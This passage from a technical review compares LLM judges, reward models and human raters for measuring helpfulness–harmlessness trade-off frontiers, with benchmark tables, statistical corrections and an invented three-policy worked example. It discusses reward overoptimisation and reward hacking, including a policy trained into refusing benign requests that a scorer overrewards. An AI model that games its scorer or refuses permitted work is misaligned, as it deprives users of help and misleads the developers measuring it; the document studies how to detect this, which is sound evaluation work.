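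Dai and colleagues did not test an LLM judge on the same labels. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) compared a trained model with prompted language models on a dataset in which people had marked whether each summary was supported by its source article. The model, which was trained on labels of this kind, correlated with the human judgments at 0.59. The prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.42 to 0.50.

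The judges were right on 70% to 74% of summaries, about as often as human raters agreed (73%). But GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other 89% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models respond to similar features of the text, which fits the shared errors described earlier.

The trained model had an advantage because it learned from the same annotation project that supplied the test, including any quirks in how the raters worked. Specialist training doesn't always help. On difficult English-to-Chinese translations, a small metric from 2022 picked the translation that people rated higher 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On difficult Chinese-to-English translations, the metric did so 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%.

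A reward model trained for one objective may therefore track human component scores better than a general judge, if its training labels measure the quality of interest on similar text. Otherwise it can score responses badly, as the harmlessness model did when it rewarded refusing a question about yogurt.

### Choices between whole answers

Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of evaluator. Besides the correctness tests described earlier, it contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The researchers checked how often each evaluator picked the answer the user had preferred, leaving out ties. They also used each evaluator's choices to rank the 20 chatbots and compared that ranking with the users' ranking.

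| Evaluator | Kind | Matched the user's choice | Rank correlation with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Reward model | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Reward model | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | Baseline that favours length | 59.8% | 0.34 |
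| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The best single judge beat the best reward model by about one percentage point. Changing the judge's prompt could shift accuracy by more than that. The judges in the table used a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark. With a prompt from AlpacaEval, Claude's accuracy fell to 65.3% and its rank correlation to 0.85, while the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, fell from 66.5% to 62.8%. These results make it hard to conclude that judges as a class are better than reward models.

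Both kinds of evaluator did much worse when users had preferred the shorter answer. On those pairs, GPT-4o matched the users 52.7% of the time, Claude 52.3% and Athene-RM-70B 55.8%. The reward model Nemotron-4-340B did best, at 62.7%, while another reward model, Starling-RM-34B, reached only 39%. Selecting pairs by their outcome exaggerates the problem, because even a slight and reasonable preference for longer answers lowers agreement on this subset. Still, refusals tend to be short, so this weakness is worrying for anyone measuring the harmless end of a frontier.

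The votes can't show how well evaluators judge harmlessness, because Frick and colleagues used a moderation tool to remove conversations that might be harmful. The remaining votes are mostly about which answer was more useful or better written.

Later studies have found similar accuracy but tested only one kind of evaluator at a time. Jia and colleagues' 2025 test, described earlier, covered only reward models. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 66% to 67% accuracy for three much newer LLM judges on much longer work. These results don't show whether the best judges' small lead over the best reward models has grown or disappeared since 2024.

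#### Data analysis with real users

DSArena is a site where people submit their own data and a question, then choose between complete analyses by two unnamed models. Sun and colleagues collected 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months. On 500 of the comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the three judges can't be distinguished on these results.

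People and judges tended to choose different kinds of reports. The table shows how often each group chose the report with more of a given feature, or the one that took less time to produce.

| Feature of the chosen report | People | Average of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Faster | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More files produced | 64.9% | 71.7% |
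| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |

In their written explanations, the judges often cited validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. In one survival analysis, a user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other. Two said it handled incomplete observations well and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

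In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo each chose the more correct report 29 times and Claude chose it 25 times, while the users chose it only 15 times. This is one of the few direct measurements of how people and judges resolve the same conflict, and it suggests that the judges put much more weight on correctness than the users did.

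But the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. Some users may have disagreed, or may have missed a statistical error that they would not have accepted in exchange for better charts. The sample is also small, so the true rate for users could be anywhere from about 26% to 56%. A developer might reasonably prefer the judges' choices here, even though the judges agree less with users. Matching people is a good goal for qualities people can assess, such as clarity, but a weaker one for errors most of them would overlook.

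### Rankings of policies

An evaluator can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank policies correctly, because random errors tend to cancel. Suppose people prefer policy A's answers to policy B's 60% of the time, and an evaluator matches each human choice with 57% probability, whichever policy the person chose. The evaluator will then prefer A in

0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.40 = 51.4%

of comparisons. A's lead is much smaller but still in the right direction, and enough comparisons would reveal it. This is probably how Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B combined 56.6% accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.95.

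The length baseline was right more often on individual pairs, but its ranking was far worse. Its errors consistently favour chatbots that write at length, so adding more prompts doesn't cancel them out. For locating a frontier, an evaluator with low accuracy and no particular bias may be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors all favour one end.

DSArena's judges matched users about as often as the best judges in the 2024 benchmark, but their rankings of 12 models agreed much less with the users' rankings. The correlations were 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The weaker agreement may come from the judges' different preferences about figures and tool use, from sampling noise, or from both. Each model appears in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons, against roughly 1,600 per model in the 2024 data. Sun and colleagues conclude that replacing users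 with judges would change the ranking. That is true of their sample, but a larger one might well show closer agreement.

Users' rankings also depended on the reasons they gave for their votes. Claude Opus 5 came first overall and among votes that cited completeness or better charts, while GPT-5.6 Sol came first among votes that cited accuracy. An evaluator that reproduced the overall ranking would still rank the wrong model first for someone who cared only about accuracy.

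#### Safe RLHF's gains, according to people and GPT-4

Dai and colleagues' evaluation is more relevant to trade-offs because they ranked the same models separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and trained it in three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. They had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers on each objective, then converted the results into Elo ratings. The percentages below use the standard Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

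| Evaluator | Helpfulness gain, Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | Implied win rate | Harmlessness gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 89% | 238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 80% | 268 | 82% |

Dai and colleagues call the human and GPT-4 evaluations "almost consistent", and both show large improvements in helpfulness and harmlessness. But they differ on which improved more. In the human ratings, the gain in helpfulness is about one and a half times the gain in harmlessness, while in GPT-4's ratings, helpfulness improved slightly less than harmlessness.

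This difference could easily mean less than it seems to. The researchers fitted each set of ratings separately, and an Elo gap measures how consistently an evaluator prefers one model, not how much better it considers that model. Random errors shrink the gap. If GPT-4 had repeated the human helpfulness choices 89% of the time and reversed the rest at random, its win rate for Beaver-v3 would have been 80% and its rating gap about 245 points, as observed. GPT-4 could therefore have shared the human raters' view of helpfulness, with some noise. The researchers set Alpaca-7B to 1,000 on every scale, which aligns the starting points but not the size of a rating point.

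A reward model and a cost model (which scores harm) also rated the four models' answers. Dai and colleagues built these two scorers from preference data collected during training but did not use them in training. In the scatter plots of these scores, the answers mainly became less harmful in the first two rounds and more helpful in the third. Human safety labels show harmful responses falling from 53% for Alpaca-7B to 2.5% for Beaver-v3. All three kinds of evaluator agree on the overall direction of change.

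The agreement between GPT-4 and people is reassuring, but the test was easy. Beaver-v3 is much better than Alpaca-7B on both objectives, so comparing them didn't require weighing one objective against the other. The result is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 and people would agree when each policy is better on a different objective.

#### Two smaller comparisons with people

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) tested MORLAIF, which trains separate preference models for principles such as factuality and toxicity and combines their scores. Crowdworkers talked to two versions of Llama-2-7B at once, one trained with MORLAIF and one with a single preference model, and chose the better response at each turn or called a tie. They preferred the MORLAIF version by a large margin. GPT-4-Turbo also preferred it when comparing single responses to HH-RLHF prompts,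 though it could not call a tie.

GPT-4-Turbo's win rate for MORLAIF was roughly the human win rate plus the human tie rate. Williams considers this a sign that GPT-4-Turbo is a reasonably accurate substitute for people. The match is weaker evidence if a tie should count as half a win. For example, if people had preferred MORLAIF 45% of the time and called 20% ties, their adjusted win rate would be 55%, while GPT-4-Turbo's would be 65%, so the judge would have picked the right winner but overstated its lead. The different prompts and conversation lengths could also explain some of the gap.

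The human data also had problems. To discourage workers from using language models, Williams gave them a riddle that the models often got wrong, and then discarded about 13% of the data because an AI detector had flagged those workers' text. Such detectors make many mistakes, so the discarded data probably included some real human votes.

In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) report one of the few user studies to ask people about two objectives together. The UC-MOA method trains a model to follow a library of different preference profiles. Twelve volunteers read answers to five prompts that asked for humour or helpfulness, and chose the answer that better satisfied both aims. They preferred UC-MOA to Rewards-in-Context in 46 of 60 votes. Reward-model scores also favoured UC-MOA, placing its frontiers outside those of Rewards-in-Context on every task plotted.

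The reported significance level, below 0.001, is valid only if the 60 votes were independent, which they weren't, because all 12 people saw the same five pairs of answers. One very good joke could have won 12 votes. If each prompt counts once, even a win on all five would give a p-value of 0.06. The study supports the claim that people like UC-MOA's attempts to be both funny and helpful, but it tested only one answer per method on each prompt, so it can't confirm the shape of the frontier.

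### Choosing between answers to the same prompt

The correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores over a whole dataset, which researchers often use to validate the judge, can overstate how well the two agree on answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores reduced the correlation to 0.27.

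The difference hurt the judge's performance when it had to choose among four answers. It picked the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have achieved.

The overall correlation is a weighted sum of two parts. Let B_J and B_R be the shares of variance in the judge's scores and the reference scores that come from differences between prompts. Then

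r_overall = r_between · √(B_J · B_R) + r_within · √((1 − B_J)(1 − B_R)).

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The second term is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The rest of the 0.47, about 0.41, comes from the judge and reference scores both being higher on some prompts than on others.

When policies answer the same prompts, differences between prompts cancel out of the comparison. The part of the correlation that comes from those differences therefore cannot help rank the policies, even though it looks the most impressive. The within-prompt correlation is a better guide. Even a weak one may be enough if the errors are random, because a frontier averages over many prompts.

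Easy test cases make the problem harder to notice. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the judge's choices achieved 67% of the possible improvement, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers. Neighbouring policies on a frontier usually write similar answers, so a judge that passes a test full of obviously bad answers may still be unable to tell those similar answers apart.

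GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and about two-thirds of the pairs were tied. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, although some of these pairs were easy controls, which inflated both figures. Direct comparison is worth trying, but it isn't a reliable fix, because in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, both for a smaller judge and in a pilot with GPT-5.

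All five judges had lower correlations within prompts than overall, but the size of the gap varied. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.69 or 0.70 within prompts, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.31 and 0.23. Landesberg used the reference scores supplied with the dataset rather than reconstructing them from individual votes, so these figures are better evidence of the weakness of overall correlation as a measure than of how closely each judge matches people.

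#### Predicting gains that people notice

A reward model also has to choose between answers to the same prompt during training. Frick and colleagues tested whether their benchmark could predict the results of that training. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained one policy on each set with DPO, and put the policies on Chatbot Arena. The models received 12,190 votes in total.

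An evaluator's accuracy on human choices was the best predictor of how much users liked the policy trained with it. The correlation between the evaluator's ranking of chatbots and the users' ranking had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had ranked the 20 chatbots well, produced a policy rated 1,173, slightly below the untrained model's 1,178. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate of the nine evaluators, produced the best policy, rated 1,216. Four of the nine policies were rated lower than the untrained model, but the differences were too small to show that training had made them worse.

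This fits the covariance formula for training, which depends on how well a scorer separates answers to the same prompt. It seems to conflict with Shang and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts gains poorly, but they measured gains with another reward model and used different training methods. Neither study is large enough to settle this. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their measures and the human ratings, but with only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures, so the best ones probably look better than they are.

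A reward model's results on its weakest prompt categories predicted the human ratings better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any category. The same may be true of objectives, though they didn't test this. If so, a scorer with a good average across helpfulness and harmlessness could still lead to poor results at the end of the frontier where it is weakest.

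### Which person the evaluator should match

An evaluator can reproduce the average person's component scores perfectly and still be wrong about what a particular person prefers. Pan and colleagues measured this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and choose an overall winner. For pairs where one answer dominated the other on the component scores, they checked whether a given rater preferred the dominant answer overall.

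With the rater's own component scores, the dominant answer was the wrong choice in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. Replacing those scores with the average of the other three raters' scores raised this to 780 cases, or 28.8%. Averaging wasn't the cause, because disagreement was still 29 percentage points higher with one other rater's scores than with the rater's own, on a smaller set of 2,175 pairs.

This test included no reward models or LLM judges, but the result suggests a limit for both. On pairs like these, an evaluator that perfectly predicted the other raters' average scores would match the intended rater's overall choice only 71% of the time. The 66% to 68% accuracy that good evaluators reach on Chatbot Arena and DSArena may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it sounds, although the limit could differ on those sites.

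The 0.6% figure may be too low. If a rater's overall impression of an answer influences their individual scores (a halo effect), those scores will predict the rater's overall choice very well without having caused it. Another rater's scores aren't influenced by that impression, so real differences in how people see the answers may account for only part of the 28-point increase.

The result also seems at odds with Cao and colleagues' finding that people who choose different winners mostly agree about the answers' attributes. The explanation may be that Cao and colleagues used narrow attributes such as directness and caution, while helpfulness is close to an overall verdict. Two people can agree that an answer is more cautious but disagree about whether that makes it more helpful. If this explanation is right, giving an evaluator a broad objective such as helpfulness does not remove the influence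 of personal priorities, because the score already reflects part of the trade-off.

#### How people settle conflicts between their own scores

HUMAINE, a larger dataset, shows how people's overall choices relate to their own scores when those scores conflict. Its participants compared conversations on four criteria (task performance, communication style, interaction flow, and trust, ethics and safety) and chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues used 30,425 comparisons to test several rules for predicting that choice. The last row below comes from subtracting one rule's counts from another's.

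| How one person's four scores were divided | Comparisons with an overall winner | Person chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at least as good on everything and better on something | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three criteria favoured one answer and one favoured the other | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two criteria favoured one answer, one favoured the other, one tied | 2,002 | 13.1% |

People rarely chose an answer that was worse by their own scores. When the scores conflicted, they usually chose the answer that won on more criteria, but less reliably as its lead narrowed. Judges on TradeoffBench also tended to count criteria, which may match human choices fairly well in ordinary conversations.

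Participants gave little priority to safety when it was outnumbered. Pan and colleagues' counts imply that trust, ethics and safety was the lone opposing criterion in 225 of the 723 three-to-one conflicts. People chose the answer that was worse on that criterion in 211 (94%) of them. They went against other lone criteria in 97% of cases, a difference small enough to be chance. A judge told to put harmlessness first, like the one in RACO's evaluation, would have disagreed with most of these people.

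The scores don't show that people are indifferent to safety, because they record only which answer was better on each criterion, and most of these differences were probably slight. Knowing that people prefer a much clearer answer to a slightly more trustworthy one doesn't tell us how they would judge an answer containing dangerous instructions. The red-team prompts in RACO's evaluation were also quite different from ordinary conversations.

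An evaluator might match a person better if it learned that person's priorities. On MultiPref, Pan and colleagues kept only the weightings consistent with up to four of each rater's earlier choices on conflicting pairs. This decided 110 more pairs, but wrongly for 16 of the 106 that had an overall winner (15%). For two of the 80 raters, no weighting fitted all of their earlier choices. An evaluator can learn something about a person's priorities from a few choices, but not enough to treat the resulting weights as settled.

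### The missing comparison on a frontier

None of these studies had people, reward models and LLM judges score the same policies at several points along a trade-off frontier. The 2024 benchmark includes both kinds of evaluator and thousands of human votes, but the votes record only overall preferences, and the researchers removed potentially harmful conversations. MultiPref and HUMAINE include human scores for separate qualities, but the audits of them compared people with one another. In UC-MOA, reward models scored whole frontiers, but volunteers saw only one answer per method on five prompts.

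Dai and colleagues had most of what such a comparison needs. To test Safe RLHF against fixed weightings, they trained seven policies with different fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, and plotted their win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. Very high or low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and Safe RLHF did better than the policies in between. But GPT-4 supplied all the win rates on that plot, and the human Elo ratings covered only Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver models, not the seven policies.

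It is therefore unknown whether people would put the same policies on the frontier as GPT-4 did, or would see the same loss of helpfulness for each gain in harmlessness. People and evaluators might agree about a balanced policy that answers most questions well, but disagree about one that refuses so often that its harmlessness depends on how one counts refusals.

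## How to check a frontier claim with several evaluators

No study has had people, reward models and LLM judges score the same frontier, so anyone who wants to rely on a frontier has to check it themselves. Much of the checking takes little compute if the developer saved the policies' answers, because rescoring them requires no training. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the test prompts, the preference weights and the judge's instructions before looking at any scores. Include benign requests as well as dangerous ones, and record which is which.
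2. Score every policy's answers on each objective with the training scorer, a held-out reward model and an LLM judge from another model family.
3. Redraw the prompts at random many times, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
4. For each pair of policies, report how often one dominates the other across the redraws and seeds, separately for each evaluator.
5. Where the evaluators disagree about a pair, look for the cause in the saved answers and scores, then have people rate a random sample.

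Existing papers do parts of this check. Lee and colleagues rescored MAESTRO's answers with held-out reward models but no judge, while Tan and colleagues used a judge but no held-out reward model. Tan and colleagues also report how much each score varies across test prompts. Readers can use this to calculate the margin of error for one policy's score, but not for the gap between two policies that answered the same prompts. Publishing the score of every answer would let readers calculate both.

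### Three policies and one reversed ranking

Suppose a developer trains policies K, L and M with harmlessness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and claims that all three are on the frontier. The test set has 200 benign and 200 dangerous prompts. All numbers in this example are invented. Each cell gives helpfulness, then harmlessness.

| Policy | Training scorer | Held-out reward model | LLM judge (0–10) |
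|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2.0, −0.5 | 1.6, −0.3 | 7.9, 6.8 |
| L | 1.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.5 | 7.4, 8.3 |
| M | 0.5, 1.1 | 0.4, 0.3 | 5.6, 7.9 |

The evaluators agree on every ranking except one. The training scorer rates M as more harmless than L, which puts M on the frontier. The other two rate L as more harmless, so L dominates M.

To test whether this is noise, the developer draws 400 prompts with replacement 1,000 times and recalculates the averages each time. The developer keeps all the answers to a prompt together, as Landesberg did when resampling prompts. L dominates M in none of the redraws under the training scorer, in 98% under the held-out model, and in 99.9% under the judge.

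These percentages are not the probability that L really dominates M. If the two were equally harmless and L clearly more helpful, the percentage would be about equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, so it would reach 98% or more about 2% of the time. Eleven policies make 55 pairs, so a few such results could easily be due to chance. Arawjo recommends widening the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons, and warns against using the bootstrap on small test sets.

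Redrawing prompts holds the trained policies fixed, so a claim about a training method also needs training runs with new seeds. If L and M were equally harmless on average, L would come out ahead in all five seeds by chance about 3% of the time.

### Finding the cause

A scale effect is the easiest explanation to test. If a few extreme scores had produced M's higher average, M would lose most prompt-by-prompt comparisons with L even under the training scorer. But M wins 62% of them on harmlessness under the training scorer, compared with 46% under the held-out model and 44% under the judge. The evaluators rank the answers differently, so a difference in scale can't explain the reversal.

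The next step is to find which prompts cause the disagreement. M refuses 110 of the 200 benign requests, and L refuses only ten of those 110. On the 100 that only M refuses, the training scorer rates M's refusal 2 points more harmless than L's answer, while the held-out model rates it 0.8 points less harmless and the judge 1.6 points less. L and M score equally on the other 300 prompts under all three evaluators, so these 100 account for the whole disagreement.

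The starting model refused only ten benign requests, so M learned most of its refusals in training. This looks like overoptimisation, but the judge could also be underrating refusals because they are short and plain. To check, the developer shortens L's 100 answers to one unformatted sentence each and has the judge rescore them. L's lead on these prompts falls from 1.6 points to 1.2, which suggests that length and formatting explain about a quarter of the original lead.

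The judge's instructions also told it to mark down needless refusals. With that sentence removed, the lead falls to 0.1. The judge had been counting some helpfulness as harmlessness, which is a difference of priorities written into the instructions. (If the evaluators had agreed on every component score and disagreed only in their overall verdicts, identified-first evaluation would show whether the stated weights pick a winner.)

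None of this explains why the training scorer prefers M. People look at a random 60 of the 100 pairs and say which answer in each could do more harm. They call 54 pairs equal and split evenly on the other six. M's refusals are therefore hardly any safer than L's answers, and the 2-point lead that the training scorer gives M is mostly overoptimisation. The judge was also wrong to put L ahead on harmlessness, but for a different reason.

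L is about as harmless as M and much more helpful, so the developer should drop the claim that M extends the frontier. Whether M is formally off the frontier depends on the definition, because a sample can't prove an exact tie. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) excludes a model only if another scores strictly higher on every objective, so an exact tie on harmlessness would keep M on that frontier. The paper's sampling method identifies the frontier from human comparisons at a chosen confidence level. It uses fewer comparisons than usual, which could save raters a lot of work when there are many policies. With code, mathematics and instruction following as the objectives, it found three models on the frontier.

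### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

The 60 rated pairs explain the disagreement, but they can't correct the policies' average scores, because they all come from prompts that only M refused. To correct the averages, Arawjo advises drawing prompts at random from the whole test set and having people rate every policy's answers to them. Anyone who adjusts the judge's instructions should use other data to do it, or the judge will look more accurate than it is.

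Combining a few human ratings with many judge scores makes the ratings go further. If people rate n of N prompts, and R² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and theirs, the ratings are worth about

n / (1 − R²(1 − n/N))

ratings without a judge. With 60 of 400 prompts rated, that is 91 ratings when R² is 0.4 and 72 when it is 0.2. Arawjo suggests at least 30 rated prompts per policy and an R² of at least 0.4.

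Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, convert judge scores into the ratings they predict. They fit a curve f that predicts the rating from the judge's score and the answer's length, using a small rated sample from one policy. A policy's estimated quality is then

average of f over all answers + average of (rating − f) over the rated answers.

The second term corrects any remaining average error. It can also be used to test whether the curve works for another policy. They recommend rating 50 to 200 of that policy's answers. If the ratings differ clearly from the predictions on average, the policy needs its own curve. This matters on a frontier because a curve fitted to L's answers may fail on a policy that refuses as often as M.

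The method was tested on five policies and 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 standing in for the human raters. With GPT-5 ratings for 5% of the prompts, it ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of rating every prompt. Across all sample sizes, it averaged 94%, only slightly better than the raw judge's 91%.

The scores themselves improved much more, with the typical error falling by about 70%. The raw judge's 95% intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. A frontier plots these scores, so the method should help more with locating policies than with ranking them. The test also flagged a deliberately unhelpful policy, whose quality the curve overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

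The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-5 supplied the "true" ratings. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share errors that people don't make, and this experiment couldn't reveal them.

A simpler correction works for yes-or-no judgments. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample to correct its results. Suppose a judge passes 95% of harmless answers and flags 70% of harmful ones. If it passes 80% of a policy's answers, the corrected share of harmless answers is

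(0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 77%.

Landesberg and Narayan compared this simpler correction with their own method on human preferences. The correction's intervals were nine times as wide, but it stayed almost unbiased when the share of positive labels differed between the calibration sample and the test set. Their method was off by 0.14 when that share was 30% or 70% in the calibration sample and about 51% in the test set. The share of harmless answers changes along a frontier by design, so the simpler correction may be safer for harmlessness if there are enough labels.

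### When another evaluator helps

In the example, two evaluators outvoted the third. How much such a majority is worth depends on whether the evaluators make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for the average of J evaluators whose scores are on a common scale. If each evaluator's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ, the error of the average has variance

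σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

Averaging the scores of J evaluators with equal error variance and pairwise error correlation ρ gives the same variance as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. Three evaluators are equivalent to three independent ones if ρ is 0, 1.5 if it is 0.5, and 1.07 if it is 0.9. However many evaluators are added, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or two when ρ is 0.5.

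It is tempting to treat agreement as a sign that the errors are small. But if the evaluators are equally generous on each prompt, the expected spread of their scores around the average is

σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1) / J,

and the two variances add up to σ². Disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. With three evaluators and a ρ of 0.9, the spread is just 0.07σ², while the average keeps 0.93σ² of error. The evaluators look nearly unanimous, yet their average is almost as unreliable as any one of them.

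Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose every evaluator overrates refusals by 1 point. They would give the same scores if refusals really were 1 point better and their ratings were correct. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an automatic check of the answer.

The outside evidence has errors too. Researchers often measure evaluators' errors against a stronger judge, and any noise in that judge's scores then looks like an error that all the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two references with unrelated errors avoids this problem. A human label and an exact answer check would be better references than two similar language models.

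Adding an evaluator of similar accuracy usually reduces the error of the average score, though the reduction may be tiny. It can increase the error if the new scores nearly duplicate another evaluator's, because that evaluator's mistakes then count twice. Adding a much less accurate evaluator can also increase the error. If two evaluators have unrelated errors and one has more than three times the error variance of the other, the better one alone is more accurate than their plain average.

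Optimisation can also cancel the benefit of adding evaluators. When a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how much the chosen answer is overrated grows with √(log K). Going from 4 answers to 32 raises this bound by 58%, while going from one effective evaluator to 1.5 lowers it by only 18%.

In their tests, four real evaluators were worth about 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test on school mathematics, the average of five evaluators picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single evaluator (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

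Random errors mostly average out over the prompts used to measure a frontier, so another evaluator mainly helps against errors that consistently favour one policy. An evaluator with different training data helps more than several similar ones. Reporting the evaluators separately also makes sense, because averaging the three in the example would have hidden the problem with M's refusals.

### Predicting what people would gain

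A developer may also want to know whether further optimisation against a scorer would produce answers that people rate higher. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) presents PACE, a method for predicting this before any training. PACE needs a set of answers, each with the scorer's score and at least two human ratings.

They model optimisation with the exponential formula given earlier for ideal training, where r is an answer's score and t is the optimisation pressure. They measure how far this moves the distribution of answers by the KL divergence, d, which is zero when nothing has changed. For small changes, the gain in the average human rating is approximately

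A√d + Bd.

The first-order term follows from the covariance identity. If h is the human rating, its average initially rises by t · Cov(h, r), while d grows as t²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Solving for t gives √(2d)/σ, so

A = √2 · Cov(h, r) / σ.

This equals √2 times the correlation between scores and ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. A therefore measures how well the scorer agrees with people across the whole set of answers.

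The second-order term corrects for what happens as optimisation concentrates on high-scoring answers. Let z be the score in standard deviations from its mean, and g the human rating minus its mean. Then

B = E[g z²] − (2/3) · E[g z] · E[z³].

E[g z²] is negative when answers with extreme scores, high or low, have below-average ratings, for example when ratings level off among the highest-scoring answers. The rest adjusts for skewed scores. If a scorer that agrees with people gives a few answers very high scores, moving towards those answers uses more of d for the same gain. When A is positive and B is negative, the gains begin to level off.

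Choi and colleagues tested the method on 1,600 summaries from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They estimated A and B on 480 summaries, predicted the gain from favouring high-scoring summaries among the other 1,120, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The two scorers were the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, prompted as a judge. The table gives the average errors at d = 0.10, in rating points.

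| Scorer | Predicting no gain | A only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 0.0665 | 0.0155 | 0.0113 |
| Qwen judge | 0.0817 | 0.0148 | 0.0112 |

Predicting no gain gives an error equal to the average gain, so the full method's errors were about 17% of the average gain for Skywork and 14% for Qwen. Adding B reduced the error by about a quarter for each. The method was about as accurate for the reward model as for the judge, but this doesn't show which is the better scorer.

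In a related test, the Skywork model's results for consistency gave A = 0.272 and B = −0.199 over all 1,600 summaries. At d = 0.10, the A term alone gives a gain of 0.086, and adding the B term lowers it to 0.066. The average gain on the held-out summaries was 0.067.

The biggest limitation is that d = 0.10 is very gentle optimisation. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers already gives a d of about 0.19, outside the range Choi and colleagues recommend. Real training may also gain less than the formula predicts. When Choi and colleagues trained a small model with DPO, it achieved about half the ideal gain at the same d, as measured by a second reward model rather than by people.

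PACE handles one scorer and one human rating at a time, and Choi and colleagues didn't test it on trade-offs. But the formula doesn't require the two to measure the same quality. A developer could combine a harmlessness scorer with human ratings of helpfulness, and a negative A would then predict how much the first small step towards harmlessness would reduce helpfulness.

### Costs and blind spots

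The human ratings and extra training runs require the most resources. The training estimates below are based on Lee and colleagues' GPU times for one task, and the other counts are for the three-policy example unless the table gives a different basis.

| Check | Cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring with a held-out model and a judge | 2,400 scores per evaluator | Errors that all the evaluators share |
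| Redrawing prompts | Almost nothing | Consistent errors, or an unrepresentative set of prompts |
| Four more training seeds | About 36 GPU hours for MAESTRO, or 408 for eleven weighted-sum policies | A scorer's faults, which every seed can learn |
| Win rates from saved scores | Almost nothing | Which evaluator is right |
| Shortened answers and edited instructions | 100 rewrites and a few hundred judge scores | Biases that nobody thought to test |
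| Human comparison of disputed pairs | 60 pairs, times the number of raters | Harms that raters overlook, or errors on prompts where the evaluators agree |
| Calibrating the judge | 50–200 ratings per policy for each objective | Errors that cancel out in a policy's average |
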